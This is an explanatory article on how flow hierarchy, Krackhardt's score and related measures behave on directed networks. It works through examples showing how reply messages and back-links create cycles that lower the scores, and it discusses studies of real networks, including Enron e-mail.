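# How reply messages and added loops distort hierarchy scores for directed networks

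## What flow hierarchy and Krackhardt's score count

A hierarchy score is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely a network of one-way relations resembles a pure chain of command. Researchers use such scores to compare organisations, food webs, supply chains and software. Luo and Magee (2010), in *Detecting Evolving Patterns of Self-Organizing Networks by Flow Hierarchy Measurement*, proposed flow hierarchy, the share of a network's links that lie on no loop. David Krackhardt's score, published in 1994, is based on the number of pairs of people between whom the line of command can run only one way. Both scores fall as loops appear, and even an ordinary reply to an instruction creates one.

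### Networks, cycles and components

A directed network consists of nodes and links, and each link points from one node to another. Unless stated otherwise, links here point from the sender of an instruction to its recipient. One node can reach another if following links in the direction they point leads from the first to the second. A cycle is a path that returns to its starting node, and the shortest cycle consists of two nodes that link to each other.

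In a network of six people, A to F, A sits at the top and has arrows to B and F. B has an arrow to C, and C has arrows to D and E. A sixth arrow runs from D back up to B, closing the cycle B → C → D → B. Coscia (2021), in *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist*, explains that a cycle fits poorly with hierarchy because the boss's order travels down and a subordinate then hands it back to the boss.

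A strongly connected component is a largest possible group of nodes that can all reach each other. In the drawing, B, C and D form one component, and A, E and F each form their own. Shrinking each component to a single dot and keeping the arrows between dots gives the condensed graph, which here has four dots. A points to F and to the dot for B, C and D, which points to E. A condensed graph never contains a cycle, because the nodes in dots on a cycle could all reach each other and would already have formed a single component.

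### Flow hierarchy

With components in hand, the definition is short:

flow hierarchy = 1 − (links inside strongly connected components) / (all links)

Three of the six links in the drawing lie inside the component of B, C and D, so the score is 0.5.

The formula relies on the fact that a link from u to v lies on a cycle exactly when u and v belong to the same component. If the link lies on a cycle, the rest of that cycle leads from v back to u, so the two can reach each other and share a component. Conversely, if they share a component, some path leads from v to u, and the link from u to v completes a cycle with that path. The formula therefore doesn't require listing the cycles, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

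The *flow_hierarchy* function in NetworkX, a Python library for network analysis, works this way. It finds the components with Tarjan's algorithm, a depth-first search that follows each link once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of links.

Luo and Magee originally calculated the same score with a method that needs more computation. They built a matrix with one row and one column per link, and entered a 1 wherever the row's link ends at the node where the column's link starts. Raising this matrix to the power p shows which links lead to which in p steps. They recorded the first power at which each cell became non-zero, trying powers up to the number of links, then checked the diagonal. A link whose diagonal cell stays empty never leads back to itself, so it lies on no cycle. In their seven-link example, only one link lies on no cycle, so the score is 1/7. The matrix grows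 with the square of the number of links, so the last Linux kernel in their data, with 11,315 links, needs 128 million cells. They noted that a depth-first search could replace the matrix powers.

Coscia works a larger example through the condensed graph. The network has 20 links. Condensing it leaves 11 arrows, but one of these stands for two original links that ran from the same node into the same component, so it carries a weight of 2 and the arrows add up to 12. The score is 12/20, or 0.6, and the other eight links lie inside components. (Forget the double weight and you get 0.55, which is wrong.)

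Hierarchy can also be measured by counting nodes instead of links. *Random walk hierarchy measure* (2015) defines *orderability* as the fraction of nodes that take part in no cycle. Luo and Magee considered such a measure and rejected it because it can miss the clear order in layered networks. In their example, every node lies on a cycle with others on its own layer, while the links between layers all run the same way. Orderability is 0, but flow hierarchy is 0.40 because it counts the links between layers.

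Flow hierarchy also differs from the number of links that must be deleted to remove every cycle. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) gives the example of a network in which every link lies on a cycle but all the cycles share one link. The network's flow hierarchy is 0, although deleting the shared link would remove every cycle.

Coscia objects instead that the score is too lenient, since any network without cycles gets a perfect 1, even one with more bosses than workers. But one of the same examples shows that the score can also be too harsh, because reversing a single link in a wheel-shaped network lowers the score from 1 to below 0.5.

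Luo and Magee devised flow hierarchy to find out whether hierarchy emerges in networks that grow without a central designer. The Linux kernel, where a link means that one piece of source code calls another, scored 0.70 in its first version of September 1991, dropped to 0.45 by January 1992 as outside contributors joined, and reached 0.91 in May 1999. They read this as support for Herbert Simon's idea that evolving systems tend towards hierarchy. They also compared each network with random ones of the same size, because a random network's score falls towards zero as the number of links per node rises and creates more paths back to any starting node. The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* scores only 0.12, but random networks with as many nodes and links average 0.0009, so a network with a low raw score can still have far more order than chance would produce.

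### Krackhardt's four conditions

Krackhardt started from the organisation chart. A pure chart is an out-tree, or arborescence, in which one person at the root can reach everybody and everybody else has exactly one immediate superior. *A second look at Krackhardt's graph theoretical dimensions of informal organizations* (Everett and Krackhardt, 2011) restates the four conditions from 1994 that identify such a tree.

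1. Connectedness: ignoring the direction of links, the network hangs together in one piece.
2. Hierarchy: if x can reach y, then y cannot reach x.
3. Efficiency: a piece with q nodes has exactly q − 1 linked pairs, the fewest that will hold it together.
4. Least upper bound: any two nodes in the same piece have a common superior who can reach both, and who stands on a path to each of them from every other common superior.

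A network meets all four of Krackhardt's conditions if and only if it is an out-tree. In the proof, the search for the root can start at any node. If that node cannot reach some other node, the two have a common superior, which reaches every node the first one did and at least one more. Repeating this step eventually leads to a node that reaches all the others.

Each condition has its own score, of the form

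score = 1 − V / MaxV

where V is the number of violations and MaxV the largest number possible. For the hierarchy condition a violation is a pair of nodes that can reach each other. The drawing has three: B and C, C and D, B and D.

Everett and Krackhardt describe MaxV, for all four scores together, as the maximum for a fixed number of nodes. Read literally, that means all 15 pairs in the drawing, which gives a score of 1 − 3/15 = 0.8. The sna package for social network analysis in the programming language R uses a narrower maximum. Butts's manual page *hierarchy* defines the score as the fraction of "non-null" pairs in the reachability graph that are asymmetric. The reachability graph has a link from x to y whenever x can reach y by any path, and a pair is non-null if at least one of the two can reach the other. In the drawing, only A can reach F, and F reaches nobody, so the pairs of F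 with B, C, D and E drop out. That leaves 11 pairs and a score of 1 − 3/11, about 0.73. The source code in *R/gli.R* (Butts 2004) agrees with the manual. It divides the number of mutual pairs by the total number of mutual and asymmetric pairs and subtracts the result from 1.

The narrower maximum seems better, and a simple case settles the choice.

If four people form two separate pairs, and the members of each pair exchange messages only with each other, nobody ranks above anybody else. Krackhardt's score is 0 under the software's rule, but 0.67 if all six possible pairs are used as the maximum.

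Other descriptions of the score differ more from Krackhardt's definition. LibreTexts' *Krackhardt's Graph Theoretical Dimensions of Hierarchy*, a teaching text, counts only pairs with direct links in both directions. This works as a test for a perfect tree, because Everett and Krackhardt proved that a connected and efficient network without two-way links must also satisfy the hierarchy condition. But as a score, it misses every cycle of three or more. Three people who command each other in a ring, for example, have no two-way link, but they have no ranking either. Everett and Krackhardt kept the reachability version for this reason. Carley and Reminga's *ORA* (2004), the manual for a program that analyses organisations, reverses the scale by defining hierarchy as the reciprocity of the reachability network, so a pure tree scores 0. Unless the user asks for the Krackhardt measure by name,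 the R function returns the share of all pairs that have a direct link in one direction only, which is 0.02 for a perfect tree of 100 people.

| What the rule counts | Count in the drawing | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links on no cycle (flow hierarchy) | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Pairs with one-way reach, among pairs with any reach (Krackhardt hierarchy, Butts) | 8 of 11 | 0.73 |
| Pairs without mutual reach, among all pairs | 12 of 15 | 0.80 |
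| Linked pairs without a direct return link (LibreTexts) | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Pairs with a direct link one way only, among all pairs (default in R) | 6 of 15 | 0.40 |

Flow hierarchy and the software's version of Krackhardt hierarchy are both 1 when the network has no cycle and both 0 when no link runs between components. Between these extremes they differ, because flow hierarchy counts links and Krackhardt hierarchy counts pairs. If B in the drawing also instructs D directly, flow hierarchy drops from 0.50 to 3/7, or 0.43, even though the new link points down the chain. Krackhardt hierarchy stays at 0.73 because B could already reach D.

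Krackhardt wanted to use these numbers to compare informal organisations, the networks of advice and contact that form alongside the official chart. Researchers could then ask whether the structure of these networks is related to a firm's profits or how it copes with a crisis.

### From a message log to a network

A log of e-mail, or of traffic between software agents, lists the sender, recipient and time of each message. To compute a hierarchy score from it, an analyst first draws a message graph, with a node for every participant and a link from sender to recipient wherever the log records a message. The analyst makes three choices when drawing this graph.

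Both scores depend on whether all the links in a network stand for the same thing. In a message graph, one link stands for an instruction and another for the "done" that comes back, and together they make a cycle. Luo and Magee's supply chains show how much this can change a score. They point out that goods move from supplier to customer and payments move the other way, but they drew only the goods, and the Japanese car industry scored 0.9988. If they had drawn the payments too, every link would have had a partner in the opposite direction and the score would have been 0. Reversing every link leaves both scores unchanged, because a cycle run backwards is still a cycle.

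Hierarchy scores also depend on the time window the graph covers. If A writes to B on Monday and B writes to A on Thursday, neither day's graph has a cycle, but the week's graph does. Widening the window never takes a link off a cycle, though flow hierarchy may still rise if the extra days add enough links that aren't on cycles. The graph also leaves out the order of the messages. If B's only message to C went out before A first wrote to B, B can't have passed anything from A on to C, but A still counts as able to reach C in Krackhardt's score.

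The last choice is whether to weight links by message volume. Luo and Magee give a weighted version of flow hierarchy, which divides the weight of the links that are not on any cycle by the total weight of all links. Suppose every link in the drawing carries ten messages except the one from D up to B, which carries one. The weighted score is 30/51, or 0.59, compared with 0.50 without weights. The increase is small because the single message from D still puts all the traffic from B to C and from C to D on a cycle. Krackhardt's score, as Butts computes it, ignores weights.

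Analysts who want a plain network often set a threshold instead, keeping only links with a minimum number of messages. A threshold of two removes the link from D to B, and both scores rise to 1. In the manual page, Butts advises reading hierarchy scores alongside density, the share of possible links that are present, especially when a threshold determines that density. Krackhardt's measures are informative only within a fairly narrow range of size and density, Butts adds, because in a larger or denser network nearly everyone can soon reach everyone else.

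## How few back-links bring the scores to zero

A back-link runs from a lower node to a higher one, as when a junior employee reports to the head of the firm. Its effect on a hierarchy score depends on the shape of the organisation. In a chain of command of any length, a single back-link can take both flow hierarchy and Krackhardt's score from 1 to 0. If a manager has nine direct subordinates, the scores stay above 0 until all nine have replied.

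### What a single back-link does

Take a network without cycles and add a link from a low node y to a high node x. Every link on every path from x down to y now lies on a cycle, because the new link leads from the end of the path back to its start. No other old link does. The network had no cycle before, so any cycle must use the new link, and the rest of that cycle is a path from x to y. If p of the m original links lie on such paths, then

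flow hierarchy = (m − p) / (m + 1)

The nodes on those paths form one strongly connected component, and each pair of them becomes a violation in Krackhardt's score.

In a chain of ten people, nine links run from top to bottom. Adding a link from the last person to the first turns the chain into a ring, and both scores drop from 1 to 0. *Random walk hierarchy measure* describes the reverse case, in which deleting one link from a ring raises both scores to 1.

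Adding forward links does not stop a single back-link from bringing the scores to zero. Suppose each of the ten people instructs everyone below, which makes 45 links. Every link from a person u to a lower person v lies on a path from the top person to the bottom one, so one report from the bottom to the top puts all 46 links on cycles. In each of the 45 pairs of people, both can now reach each other, so Krackhardt's score is also 0, even though only one of the 46 links points up.

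Shorter back-links lower the scores less. If the added link climbs five levels in the chain of ten, six of the ten links lie on a cycle and flow hierarchy is 0.40. In the dense ranking, the same back-link puts 16 of the 46 links on cycles, so flow hierarchy is 30/46, or 0.65. Krackhardt's score is 0.67 in both networks, because 15 of the 45 pairs can reach each other.

In a star, by contrast, where one manager instructs nine subordinates, both scores reach 0 only after all nine have replied. Each reply closes a cycle of two links. Flow hierarchy is 8/10 (0.80) after one reply, 4/14 (0.29) after five and 1/17 (0.06) after eight. Krackhardt's score at the same points is 0.94, 0.62 and 0.20.

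Some back-links have no effect. In a tree, a worker in one division might write to the head of another. The link points up, but that head has no path down to the worker, so no cycle forms and both scores stay at 1. If a worker in the second division then writes to the head of the first, the two links close a cycle through both divisions, so the effects of back-links don't simply add up.

### The fewest links for any shape

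Kapali Eswaran and Robert Tarjan worked out in 1976 how many links it takes to let every node reach every other. In their terms, a source has outgoing links but no incoming ones, a sink has incoming links but no outgoing ones, and an isolated node has neither. As *Making Bidirected Graphs Strongly Connected* (2017) restates the theorem, the fewest links that make an acyclic network of two or more nodes strongly connected is

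max(number of sources, number of sinks) + number of isolated nodes

Every source needs an incoming link, every sink needs an outgoing one, and an isolated node needs both. A link from a sink to a source meets two of these needs at once, so the minimum is the number of incoming links needed or the number of outgoing links needed, whichever is larger. Proving that this many links are always enough is harder. Eswaran and Tarjan did it by pairing sources with sinks that they can reach, joining the pairs into one large cycle, and then attaching the remaining sources and sinks.

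The hierarchy scores don't need the adjustment for isolated nodes, because an isolated node has no links and belongs to no reachable pair, so it affects neither score. The minimum number of added links that brings both scores to 0 is therefore the larger of the number of sources and the number of sinks.

| Network | Sources | Sinks | Fewest added links for a score of 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
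| Chain of 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking of 10, each instructing everyone below | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Manager with 9 subordinates | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Three layers of 4, each node linked to the whole next layer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Binary tree of 15 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| The same tree, with all 8 leaves also sending to one collector | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A tree has one source, its root, and its sinks are its leaves, the nodes with nothing below them. Each leaf needs an outgoing link of its own, so a tree needs one added link per leaf.

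If the network already has some cycles, the same count applies to its condensed graph. *Distributed Graph Augmentation Protocols to Achieve Strong Connectivity in Multi-Agent Networks* (2024) states this version for any weakly connected network and identifies which added links reduce the number still needed by one. With a single source component and several sinks, a link from a sink to the source does so. In a tree, therefore, linking each leaf to the root reduces the number of links still needed by one.

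The last row of the table is the one I'd least have expected from the organisation chart.

Suppose the eight workers at the bottom of the tree all pass their output to one editor. The editor commands nobody and the tree above is unchanged, but the network now has a single sink. If the editor then sends a report to the root, that one added link puts all 23 links on cycles.

Both scores also fall to 0 if the eight leaves pass a document along in a row and the last one sends it to the root. Only one of these eight added links goes up the hierarchy, and the other seven run between people of equal rank.

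### A tree of fifteen nodes

The tree in the table has one director, two division heads, four team leaders and eight workers. Its 14 links all point down. The next table adds reports that workers send straight to the director. These are spread as evenly as possible, so two reports come from different divisions and four come from different teams.

| Workers reporting to the director | Links on cycles | Flow hierarchy | Mutual pairs among reachable pairs | Krackhardt hierarchy |
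| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 of 14 | 1 | 0 of 34 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 of 15 | 0.733 | 6 of 62 | 0.903 |
| 2 | 8 of 16 | 0.500 | 21 of 81 | 0.741 |
| 4 | 14 of 18 | 0.222 | 55 of 99 | 0.444 |
| 8 | 22 of 22 | 0 | 105 of 105 | 0 |

One report from a worker to the director closes a cycle that runs from the director through a division head and a team leader to the worker. The cycle contains three forward links and the report, so 11 of the 15 links are not on a cycle and flow hierarchy is 0.733.

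The four people on the cycle form six mutual pairs. Each of them can now reach the other 11 people through the director, which gives 44 one-way pairs. Those 11 people have another 12 one-way pairs among themselves, ten in the other division and two in the neighbouring team. Krackhardt's score is therefore 56 one-way pairs out of 62, or 0.903.

Krackhardt's score falls more slowly on this tree largely because the back-link creates new one-way pairs. The original tree had 34 reachable pairs. The back-link made six of them mutual and left the other 28 one-way, but it also added 28 new one-way pairs. The score treats a report to the director as a way of commanding everyone the director commands, so the worker who sends it now counts as standing above the head of the other division, for instance. Without the added pairs, the score would be 28/34, or 0.82.

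In other networks, Krackhardt's score is lower than flow hierarchy. Suppose ten people form a ring, and five others, unconnected to them, form a ranking in which each person instructs everyone below. The ring and the ranking have ten links each, so flow hierarchy is 0.50. But the ring contains 45 mutual pairs and the ranking only ten one-way pairs, so Krackhardt's score is 10/55, or 0.18.

Flow hierarchy also depends on where the reports come from. If two workers in the same team write to the director, their cycles share the links above them, and the score is 0.625 instead of 0.500. With four reports, the score is 0.389 if they all come from a single division and 0.222 if they come from different teams.

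A single back-link barely lowers the score of a large branching tree. In a binary tree of 1,023 nodes, one report from a leaf to the root puts only ten of the 1,023 links on a cycle, so the score is 0.99. In a chain of 1,023 nodes, a report from the bottom to the top puts every link on a cycle, so the score is 0. The hierarchy score based on agony, which penalizes each upward link according to how far it climbs, never reaches 0 on the 15-node tree, even with all eight reports.

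### A reply to every message

Workers reply to their immediate superior more often than to the director. If everyone in a tree of n nodes does so, each original link forms a two-link cycle with its reply, so all 2n − 2 links lie on cycles. Everyone can also reach everyone else by going up to a common superior and then down. Both scores are therefore 0 for a tree of any size or shape. A team of AI agents has this form if every worker returns its result to the agent that assigned the task.

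Partial replies lower flow hierarchy in a predictable way. Let a be the share of the tree's links that receive a reply. An unanswered link stays off every cycle, since no other route leads back up past it, while each answered link adds a second link to the total. This gives

flow hierarchy = (1 − a) / (1 + a)

If half the instructions in a tree receive a reply, flow hierarchy is 0.33, and if nine in ten do, it is 0.05. In such a tree, flow hierarchy equals 1 minus reciprocity, where reciprocity is the share of links matched by a link in the opposite direction. In other networks, flow hierarchy can be lower than 1 minus reciprocity but never higher, because every matched link lies on a cycle, and longer cycles can also include unmatched links.

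Replies to the immediate superior lower the scores less than the same number of reports to the director. If all eight workers in the 15-node tree answer their team leaders and nobody else replies, flow hierarchy is 6/22, or 0.27, and Krackhardt's score is 26/38, or 0.68. If the eight workers report to the director instead, both scores are 0.

Efficiency, one of Krackhardt's four scores, stays at 1 when every link in a tree gains a reply, because it counts linked pairs regardless of direction. Everett and Krackhardt concede that this looks inconsistent at first, since the number of links has doubled, but they argue that a two-way relation usually takes no more time and effort than a one-way relation. They would count every link in cases where each message takes a lot of time or effort, such as post between remote places.

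### Why weighting by volume does not help

Luo and Magee's weighted formula counts a link's whole weight against the hierarchy if the link is on a cycle, and none of it otherwise. This holds even when the weight is the amount of text the link carries, which seems a natural choice because acknowledgements are usually short.

A one-word reply to a thousand-word instruction therefore removes all thousand words from the hierarchical part of the traffic. If the 15-node tree carries 14 such instructions and 14 one-word replies, all 14,014 words lie inside a single component, and the weighted score is 0 even though almost all the traffic is downward. Replies as long as the instructions would give the same score.

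A single report shows how little the weights can do. Set every forward link in the 15-node tree at 1, and let one worker's report to the director carry a volume of w. The weighted score is

11 / (14 + w)

The score is 0.733 at w = 1, as before, and 0.785 at w = 0.01. It never rises above 11/14 (about 0.786) for any w above 0, but at w = 0 the link disappears and the score jumps to 1. In a chain with a link from bottom to top, the score is 0 for every w above 0.

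Homs-Dones, MacKay and colleagues (2025) object to the measure for this reason in *Circular Directional Flow Decomposition of Networks*. They study its complement, the share of flow on links that lie on a cycle, as a measure of circular flow. The complement counts all the flow on such a link as circular, even when nearly all of it runs one way. In their small example network, every link lies on a cycle, so the complement classes all of the flow as circular even though the return traffic is tiny.

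They also point out that adding weight to one link on a cycle raises this share even if the extra flow is all in one direction. More commands can therefore lower a hierarchy score. In the 15-node tree with one report of weight 1, suppose the director sends ten times as much as before to the head of the division that sent the report. The total weight rises from 15 to 24, the weight off cycles stays at 11, and the score falls from 0.73 to 0.46.

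### Back-links placed at random

The cases so far place back-links where they lower the scores most. In a ten-person chain, a back-link between two randomly chosen members climbs 3.7 levels on average and leaves an average flow hierarchy of about 0.53. Only one of the 45 possible back-links brings it to 0. In the 15-node tree, flow hierarchy averages 0.81 after a random back-link from someone to any of their superiors, compared with 0.73 after a link from a worker to the director.

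A few random back-links are enough to put most of a long chain on cycles, though. Each one covers a third of the chain on average, and stretches that overlap merge into a single component. After five random back-links, only about a fifth of the links in a chain of 1,000 nodes are still off cycles. These links are mostly near the two ends, because few random back-links start close to the bottom or finish close to the top.

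A giant strongly connected component is one that takes in a large share of a big network. In a network whose links all point at random, one forms once the average node has more than about one outgoing link, because a search that follows links outward from a node can then keep growing, where before it tended to die out. The hierarchy score falls as a result. Luo and Magee's random networks averaged 0.13 with 2.8 links per node and 0.02 with 4.2.

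Real networks often have far more links than this but still no giant component. In *Strong Connectivity in Real Directed Networks*, Rodgers, Tiňo and Johnson (2022) attribute this to the small number of backward links. They fit a level to each node so that links rise by as close to one level as possible, and call a link backward if it doesn't rise. A path of forward links can never return to its starting node, so a giant component can't form without backward links.

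They estimate the threshold by following a search that starts at the far end of the ordering and uses only backward links. If each node has b backward links on average, each step of the search reaches about b times as many nodes as the one before. The search keeps growing only if b is above 1, so they expect a giant component once there is more than about one backward link per node. They tested this on food webs and on neural, trade, metabolic and social networks, counting a network as strongly connected if its largest component held 90% of the nodes. The prediction was mostly right, except close to the threshold. A standard rule for random networks, based on how many onward links a typical link leads to, did worse and wrongly predicted giant components in many networks with a strong overall direction.

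The threshold describes typical networks and may not hold for a particular one, because a real path can mix forward and backward links. One counterexample is the dense ranking of ten people with one report from bottom to top. Only three of its 46 links run backward by the fitted levels: the report itself, the link between the top two people, and the link between the bottom two. The last two run backward because the report pulls the levels of each pair slightly out of order. The network has 0.3 backward links per person, well below the threshold, yet all ten people can reach each other.

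Rodgers and colleagues also tested how much the choice of links matters by removing links instead of adding them. In the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, they removed the most backward links first, and the giant component vanished at about the point where their formula predicted the backward links would run out. In a high-school social network, they removed 20% of the links and simulated an infection that people could catch repeatedly. The infection kept circulating when they removed links at random, but died out when they removed the most backward links, because it had no route back to where it started.

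## The case for taking a low score at face value

Even when one report from the bottom of a chain brings a hierarchy score to 0, the score can be defended as correct. Everyone on a cycle is both above and below everyone else on it, so a network full of cycles has little hierarchy to measure, whatever the organisation chart shows.

### Nobody on a cycle is in charge

Coscia argues that in a perfect hierarchy, everyone can tell who their boss is, and the boss never takes orders from them or from anyone further down. A cycle violates the second condition. If A directs B, B directs C and C directs A, each of them has a boss who is also their indirect subordinate, so naming any of them as the head would be arbitrary.

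Corominas-Murtra, Goñi and colleagues (2013), in *On the origins of Hierarchy in Complex Networks*, make the same idea a postulate. Their first requirement for a perfect hierarchy is order, which means that if x commands y, directly or through others, then y does not command x in any way. This is equivalent to Krackhardt's hierarchy condition. They conclude that only whole strongly connected components can be ranked, not their individual members.

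Rings like that of A, B and C are also why Everett and Krackhardt didn't replace the hierarchy condition with a ban on two-way links. They call that substitution "a little perverse" in most circumstances, and compare hierarchy to a magnetic force that turns everyone towards the same north pole. Every pair in the ring has a clear direction, but nobody can work out who has the most status.

A low score can also make sense as a description of how people work together. Coscia (2018), in *Using arborescences to estimate hierarchicalness in directed complex networks*, interprets a strongly connected component as a team whose members all work with each other and act as a single unit towards everyone else. On this reading, a score of 0 means that the whole organisation is one team. Suchecki and Hołyst (2022), in *Hierarchy Depth in Directed Networks*, likewise collapse loops before measuring how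 many levels a network has.

### A loop near the top costs more

Orderability, the share of nodes that lie on no cycle, depends on how many people are on cycles but not on where those people are in the network. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues add a second measure, feedforwardness, that depends on both. It uses the condensed graph, in which each dot can stand for one or more people. For every path from a dot at the top to any other dot, they divide the number of dots on the path by the number of people those dots represent, then average over all paths. A path of four dots scores 4/4 if each dot stands for one person, but 4/6 if one of them stands for three.

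Suppose one division head replies to the director in the 15-node tree from the previous section. Two of the 15 people and two of the 15 links are now on a cycle, so orderability and flow hierarchy are both 0.87. They would also be 0.87 if a worker replied to a team leader instead. Feedforwardness is 0.75 in the first case and 0.97 in the second, because every path starts at the director but only two pass through that team leader. Krackhardt's score differs slightly in the opposite direction, at 0.976 in the first case and 0.971 in the second.

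Larger components also lower the score more. If a worker reports straight to the director, four people share a component at the top, and feedforwardness drops to 0.50. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues justify the heavier penalty by the number of nodes that depend on a component near the top. In a message graph, the odd result is that the most ordinary exchange in a company, between its head and a deputy, lowers the score the most.

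The two measures can also give very different scores. If ten people form five pairs, with the members of each pair writing to each other and each pair instructing the next, everyone is on a cycle and orderability is 0. Feedforwardness is 0.50 because every dot on every path stands for two people.

Corominas-Murtra and colleagues applied the measures to 125 real networks. In gene regulatory networks, orderability is very high because few genes lie on cycles, but feedforwardness varies because those few genes sit near the top. Most of the 125 networks fell within the range of random networks with similar numbers of links, so neither a moderate amount of order nor a moderate number of loops needs a special explanation.

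### Scores that are stricter on networks without cycles

People who accept low scores for networks with cycles may still object to some of the high ones. Coscia, for example, complains that flow hierarchy is too lenient because every acyclic network scores 1. Two other scores address this complaint.

Mones, Vicsek and Vicsek (2012), in *Hierarchy measure for complex networks*, start from each node's reach, the share of the other nodes that it can get to along the links. Global reaching centrality compares the node with the greatest reach to all the rest:

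global reaching centrality = sum of (greatest reach − reach of each node) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of nodes. The score is high if one node can reach nearly everybody and most nodes can reach almost nobody. Only a star gets a perfect 1, since in any deeper tree the middle managers have some reach of their own.

Coscia's arborescence score measures how much of a network survives when it is cut down to pure trees. The procedure condenses the network, then removes all but one incoming arrow from each dot that has several. The arrow it keeps comes from the superior with the lowest closeness centrality (1 divided by the sum of its distances to everyone it can reach), usually the one nearest the root. The score is the number of surviving arrows divided by the original number. In the 20-arrow network that has a flow hierarchy of 0.60, nine arrows survive, so the arborescence score is 0.45.

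Global reaching centrality and the arborescence score both correct the leniency. Coscia's network with more bosses than workers gets 0.22 on the first and 0.33 on the second. The wheel with one reversed link gets 0.56 and 0.50. The next table lists the scores for networks from the previous section.

| Network | Flow hierarchy | Global reaching centrality | Arborescence score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
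| Tree of 15 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Tree of 15, one worker reports to the director | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Tree of 15, all eight workers report to the director | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain of 10 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Chain of 10, the last person reports to the first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking of 10, each instructing everyone below | 1 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Three layers of 4, each node linked to the whole next layer | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

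Both scores are at least as sensitive to back-links. This is surprising for global reaching centrality, because Mones and colleagues wrote that, unlike earlier measures, it does not penalise loops. They meant that it treats nodes that can reach each other as equals. But the score is calculated from differences in reach, so it falls whenever nodes become equal, and it is 0 when every node can reach every other node.

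In their own simulations, the score fell quickly as more of the added links were placed at random. They added links to trees of 2,000 nodes, pointing some down the tree and placing the rest at random. The score averaged 0.78 when a tenth of the added links were random and 0.29 when half were.

### Loops are scarce where links share a direction

If cycles are a sign of weak hierarchy, networks with a strong overall direction should have few of them. Domínguez-García, Pigolotti and Muñoz (2018) tested this in *Inherent directionality explains the lack of feedback loops in empirical networks*. They counted closed chains of linked nodes, ignoring link direction, and calculated what share were feedback loops (called cycles in the preceding sections), in which all the links point the same way round.

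Their model ranks all the nodes, and each link follows the ranking with probability γ (gamma) or goes against it with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 1 every link follows the ranking, and at γ = 1/2 the ranking has no influence.

A triangle shows how this works. Going round it in either direction means taking two steps one way along the ranking and one step back. The links therefore form a feedback loop if two follow the ranking and the right one goes against it, or the reverse. The probability is

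γ²(1 − γ) + γ(1 − γ)² = γ(1 − γ)

A loop of three nodes is a feedback loop with probability 0.25 when link directions are random and 0.09 when nine links in ten follow the ranking. For longer loops, the model averages the probability over every order in which the ranks could occur around the loop. With random directions, a loop of k nodes is a feedback loop with probability 2^(1−k). Any overall direction makes the probability fall faster as loops get longer.

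Domínguez-García and colleagues fitted γ to 28 networks, using loops of three to at most twelve nodes. All the food webs had values above 0.95. The nervous system of *C. elegans* had a value of 0.88, which implies that 11% of its triangles are feedback loops, compared with 25% if directions were random. For loops of nine nodes, the model predicts that about one in 2,900 is a feedback loop, compared with one in 256 if directions were random.

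A good fit to the loop counts doesn't by itself show that a ranking exists. In a separate check, each node was assigned a level, and the share of links rising from a lower level to a higher one correlated with γ at 0.89. This is fairly strong support for direction as the explanation for the missing loops.

The support is weaker for networks of people. All the social and technological networks had fewer feedback loops than they would if their links pointed in random directions. But the Twitter and political blog networks had more feedback loops than random networks in which every node keeps its numbers of incoming and outgoing links. For the blogs, the fitted γ is 0.74, yet only 52% of links go from a lower computed level to a higher one.

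Replies also break the model's main assumption. The model chooses each link's direction independently, but a reply exists only because someone sent an instruction first. In a tree where everyone replies, exactly half the links point down, the same share the model would assign to a network with no overall direction. Domínguez-García and colleagues counted only loops of three or more nodes, so their figures exclude loops made up of an instruction and its reply.

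### E-mail at Enron during the collapse

Cycles in message graphs can also carry information. Murshed, Uddin and Hossain (2015), in *Transitivity, hierarchy and reciprocity of organizational communication network during crisis*, studied e-mail at Enron, the American energy company that filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. They expected communication to become less hierarchical and more reciprocal as the crisis deepened, and report that it did.

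One study followed 151 Enron employees through 2001 and drew a link from one person to another only if the first had sent the second at least six e-mails in a month. The hierarchy score began to fall markedly in week 37, in September, about a month before Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. The number of cycles rose sharply during the crisis. Reciprocity generally rose too, though it dipped just after the chief executive resigned in August and again after the bankruptcy filing.

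A fall in the score therefore coincided with a real change in the company, but the cause of the fall is harder to establish. More pairs of people were also in contact at the height of the crisis, and a denser network tends to have more cycles even if people use e-mail as before. Murshed and colleagues didn't compare their weekly scores with those of random networks of equal density, and they make no causal claim.

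Returned messages cannot account for most of the cycles either. Reciprocity stayed below about 0.035 all year, so at most about one linked pair in 28 had links in both directions. The six-message threshold presumably removed many ordinary replies. The paper also describes Krackhardt's score in terms of reciprocated links instead of mutual reach, which makes its numbers hard to compare with other people's.

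The theory behind the study counts against taking a low score at face value. Murshed and colleagues argue that in a crisis leaders take control and authority moves towards the top, while most employees turn to colleagues for reassurance. They expect the formal hierarchy to tighten as the e-mail network loosens. They measured only the e-mail, so the tightening at Enron remains an assumption. But if they are right, the score fell while command was becoming more centralised.

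### What an arrow has to mean

The argument against cycles holds when an arrow from A to B means that A can direct B. A military chain of command is the standard example, and *An approach for determining and measuring network hierarchy* uses one to illustrate a perfect hierarchy. If a captain could direct a general through intermediaries, the army really would be less hierarchical, and its score should fall.

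Even here, a cycle can exaggerate the loss of hierarchy. A fire officer can order the managing director out of a building, and the managing director can direct the fire officer in almost everything else. The two form a cycle, but both know who has the final say on each matter.

The argument fails when an arrow means only that A sent something to B. Everett and Krackhardt point out that in an advice network the arrow shows who defers to whom, while information travels both ways. They also note that Krackhardt's 1994 paper never defined the relation its links represent, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

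If every message is drawn as an arrow, a 15-person tree in which everyone replies to their superior scores 0, the same as a committee of 15 in which everyone writes to everyone, even though only the tree has a chain of command. Subordinates may influence their superiors, in which case the cycles that replies create are real cycles of influence. But almost every working organisation has such cycles, and a score of 0 for all of them can't be used to compare them.

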